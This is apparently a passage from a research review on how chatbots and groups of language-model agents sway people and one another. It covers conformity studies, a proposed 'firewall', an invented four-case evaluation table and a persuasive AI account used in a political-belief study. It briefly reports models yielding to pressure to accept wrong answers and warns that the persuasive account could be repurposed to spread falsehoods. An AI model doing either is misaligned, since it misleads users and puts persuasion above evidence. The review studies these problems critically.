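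*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* compared three fixed chatbot behaviours: always disagreeing with the participant, always agreeing, and giving one argument for each side. Each participant discussed with one chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Among those who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their stance or became unsure, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. People trusted the opposing chatbot less.

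None of these chatbots changed sides because of what the participant said. A better rule is for an agent to change its answer when it receives a relevant fact or a sound argument, and to keep it when the user only repeats herself or more agents join the other side. Lee and Lee propose, but have not tested, a "firewall" that would enforce part of this rule by stopping agents from changing their answers without evidence from outside the group. The firewall would not make the agents' original answers more varied, so copies of one model could still make the same mistake.

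Prompts can help models resist pressure. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first did so in 2026, as did Soffer and colleagues' request for step-by-step reasoning. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models conformed less when one participant acted as a devil's advocate, even if the advocate's answer was wrong. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, however, dissent from an outsider sometimes backfired.

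These tests mainly pressure models to accept wrong answers, so a model that ignored everybody would get a perfect score. They don't show whether a more resistant model still accepts a valid correction. Training could create the same problem, because a model that is rewarded for standing firm in every example may learn to do so even when it is wrong. The examples would need to include users who are right and users who are wrong, with some in each group giving reasons and others only insisting.

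*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that follow a majority. It counts a switch as "informational" when the majority's answer is better than the agent's own and "harmful" when it is worse. In groups of language models, a single switch of either kind could change whether the group's gain was positive or negative. An overall conformity rate would hide this because it adds the two kinds together.

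### A test with four cases

A full test must record whether the user and the agents were right before they heard from each other. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) classifies reliance by whether the AI is right and whether the person accepts its answer. Also recording the person's first answer gives four cases, and separates advice that changed her mind from advice that repeated what she already thought.

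The figures in this example are invented. Users answer 200 two-choice questions and then consult one of three systems. Their first answers are right on 120 questions, and the agents' majority is right on 140. The table shows how many final answers are right with each system.

| Before the discussion | Questions | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, agents right | 80 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
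| User right, agents wrong | 40 | 30 | 38 | 10 |
| User wrong, agents right | 60 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| User wrong, agents wrong | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All questions | 200 | 130 | 148 | 148 |

Users and agents disagree on 100 questions. With System A, users yield on 30 of these, 10 when the agents are wrong and 20 when they are right. With System B, users also yield on 30, but the agents are wrong on only 2 of them. Final accuracy is 65% with System A and 74% with System B, even though users yield equally often. A low rate of yielding therefore doesn't show that a system helps people judge for themselves, because people may be ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice.

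Overall accuracy isn't enough either. Users of System C give way on 88 of the 100 disagreements and end up as accurate as users of System B, but they abandon 30 of their 40 correct answers. They do well only because these agents are usually right. If the agents were right in 40 of the 100 disagreements instead of 60, and users gave way to right and wrong agents at the same rates, System C's users would end up right in 54 of the disagreements and System B's in 76.

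Cases in which the user and the agents all agree are useful for judging a devil's advocate, because it can do the most good when they are all wrong and the most harm when they are all right. In the example, System B corrects 4 shared mistakes and turns 2 shared correct answers into wrong ones.

Researchers can make the same table for the agents' final answers, to see whether the agents change their answers when the user is right and keep them when she is wrong. They could then repeat the test, comparing a user who gives reasons with one who only insists, and one agent with five that give the same reasons. If insistence or the number of agents changes people's or agents' answers while the reasons stay the same, those people or agents are responding to pressure, or to a vote count that may carry little evidence.

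### Leaving people a sense of choice

Polite wording can reduce reactance. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* cites research by Tanprasert and colleagues in which a debate chatbot with a persuasive style led people to reflect more on their own views, while a combative one led them to strengthen their counterarguments. Lee and colleagues designed their AI to ask questions and avoid confrontation.

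An agent might also say, "You may see this differently, and the decision is yours." If this sentence reduces resistance, it should make the agent more persuasive, whether its advice is right or wrong. It would do so without adding any evidence, so designers can't assume that a message is harmless because it sounds respectful.

People's feeling of control is a poor guide to whether a system is pressing them. On Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, the human-like panels made people feel more in control without reliably changing how often they switched. A system that respects users' choices would make its advice easy to reject and would stop arguing once they had decided. The four-case test could show whether softer wording helps people judge advice or only makes them more likely to accept it, good or bad.

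### Using influence to correct mistakes

Song and colleagues suggest that designers could use social pressure from several agents for good purposes, such as encouraging healthier behaviour. For similar reasons, campaigns already tell people what the majority does. The objection is that pressure works the same way whether the agents are right or wrong, so users would depend entirely on whoever chose the goal.

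An accurate agent may not need a majority to inform people. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked 1,265 people to rate how strongly they believed political statements around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants then saw three responses and could change their rating. In the control group, all three came from other participants, while in the treatment group, one of the three came from an AI account that drew on news articles and adapted its argument to the reader's preferred news sources and style of reasoning.

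On a five-point scale, beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the AI account and 0.10 points without it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for one short message. People outnumbered the AI two to one, so this was not conformity to a machine majority. About 70% of the treatment group chose to follow the AI account at least once.

Proma and colleagues also report that people who had seen the AI account later followed more accurate people, but the way they measured accuracy makes this result more likely. Each participant followed three accounts, and the researchers left out the most accurate one before averaging the others. If a participant followed the AI, the researchers left out the AI and averaged both people. In the control group, they left out the most accurate of three people, which lowers the average accuracy of those who remain, even if both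 groups chose equally well.

The researchers had told the AI whether each statement was true, which is a large advantage over an ordinary chatbot. Without that information, a persuasive account would sometimes move people towards a mistake. Participants knew only that they might meet a bot, and about half of the treatment group said afterwards that they had met one. A clearly labelled account might have had a different effect.

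Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily teach people to recognise the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) measured how well people did with an AI's help and, separately, how well they judged new misinformation alone. It found no lasting improvement in their unaided judgement. An agent that asks questions might teach people more, but might also correct fewer mistakes at the time.

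The same kind of account could spread falsehoods. Proma and colleagues warn that someone could replace its safeguards but keep its persuasive style. They call for visible sources, regular audits and limits on persuasive framing.
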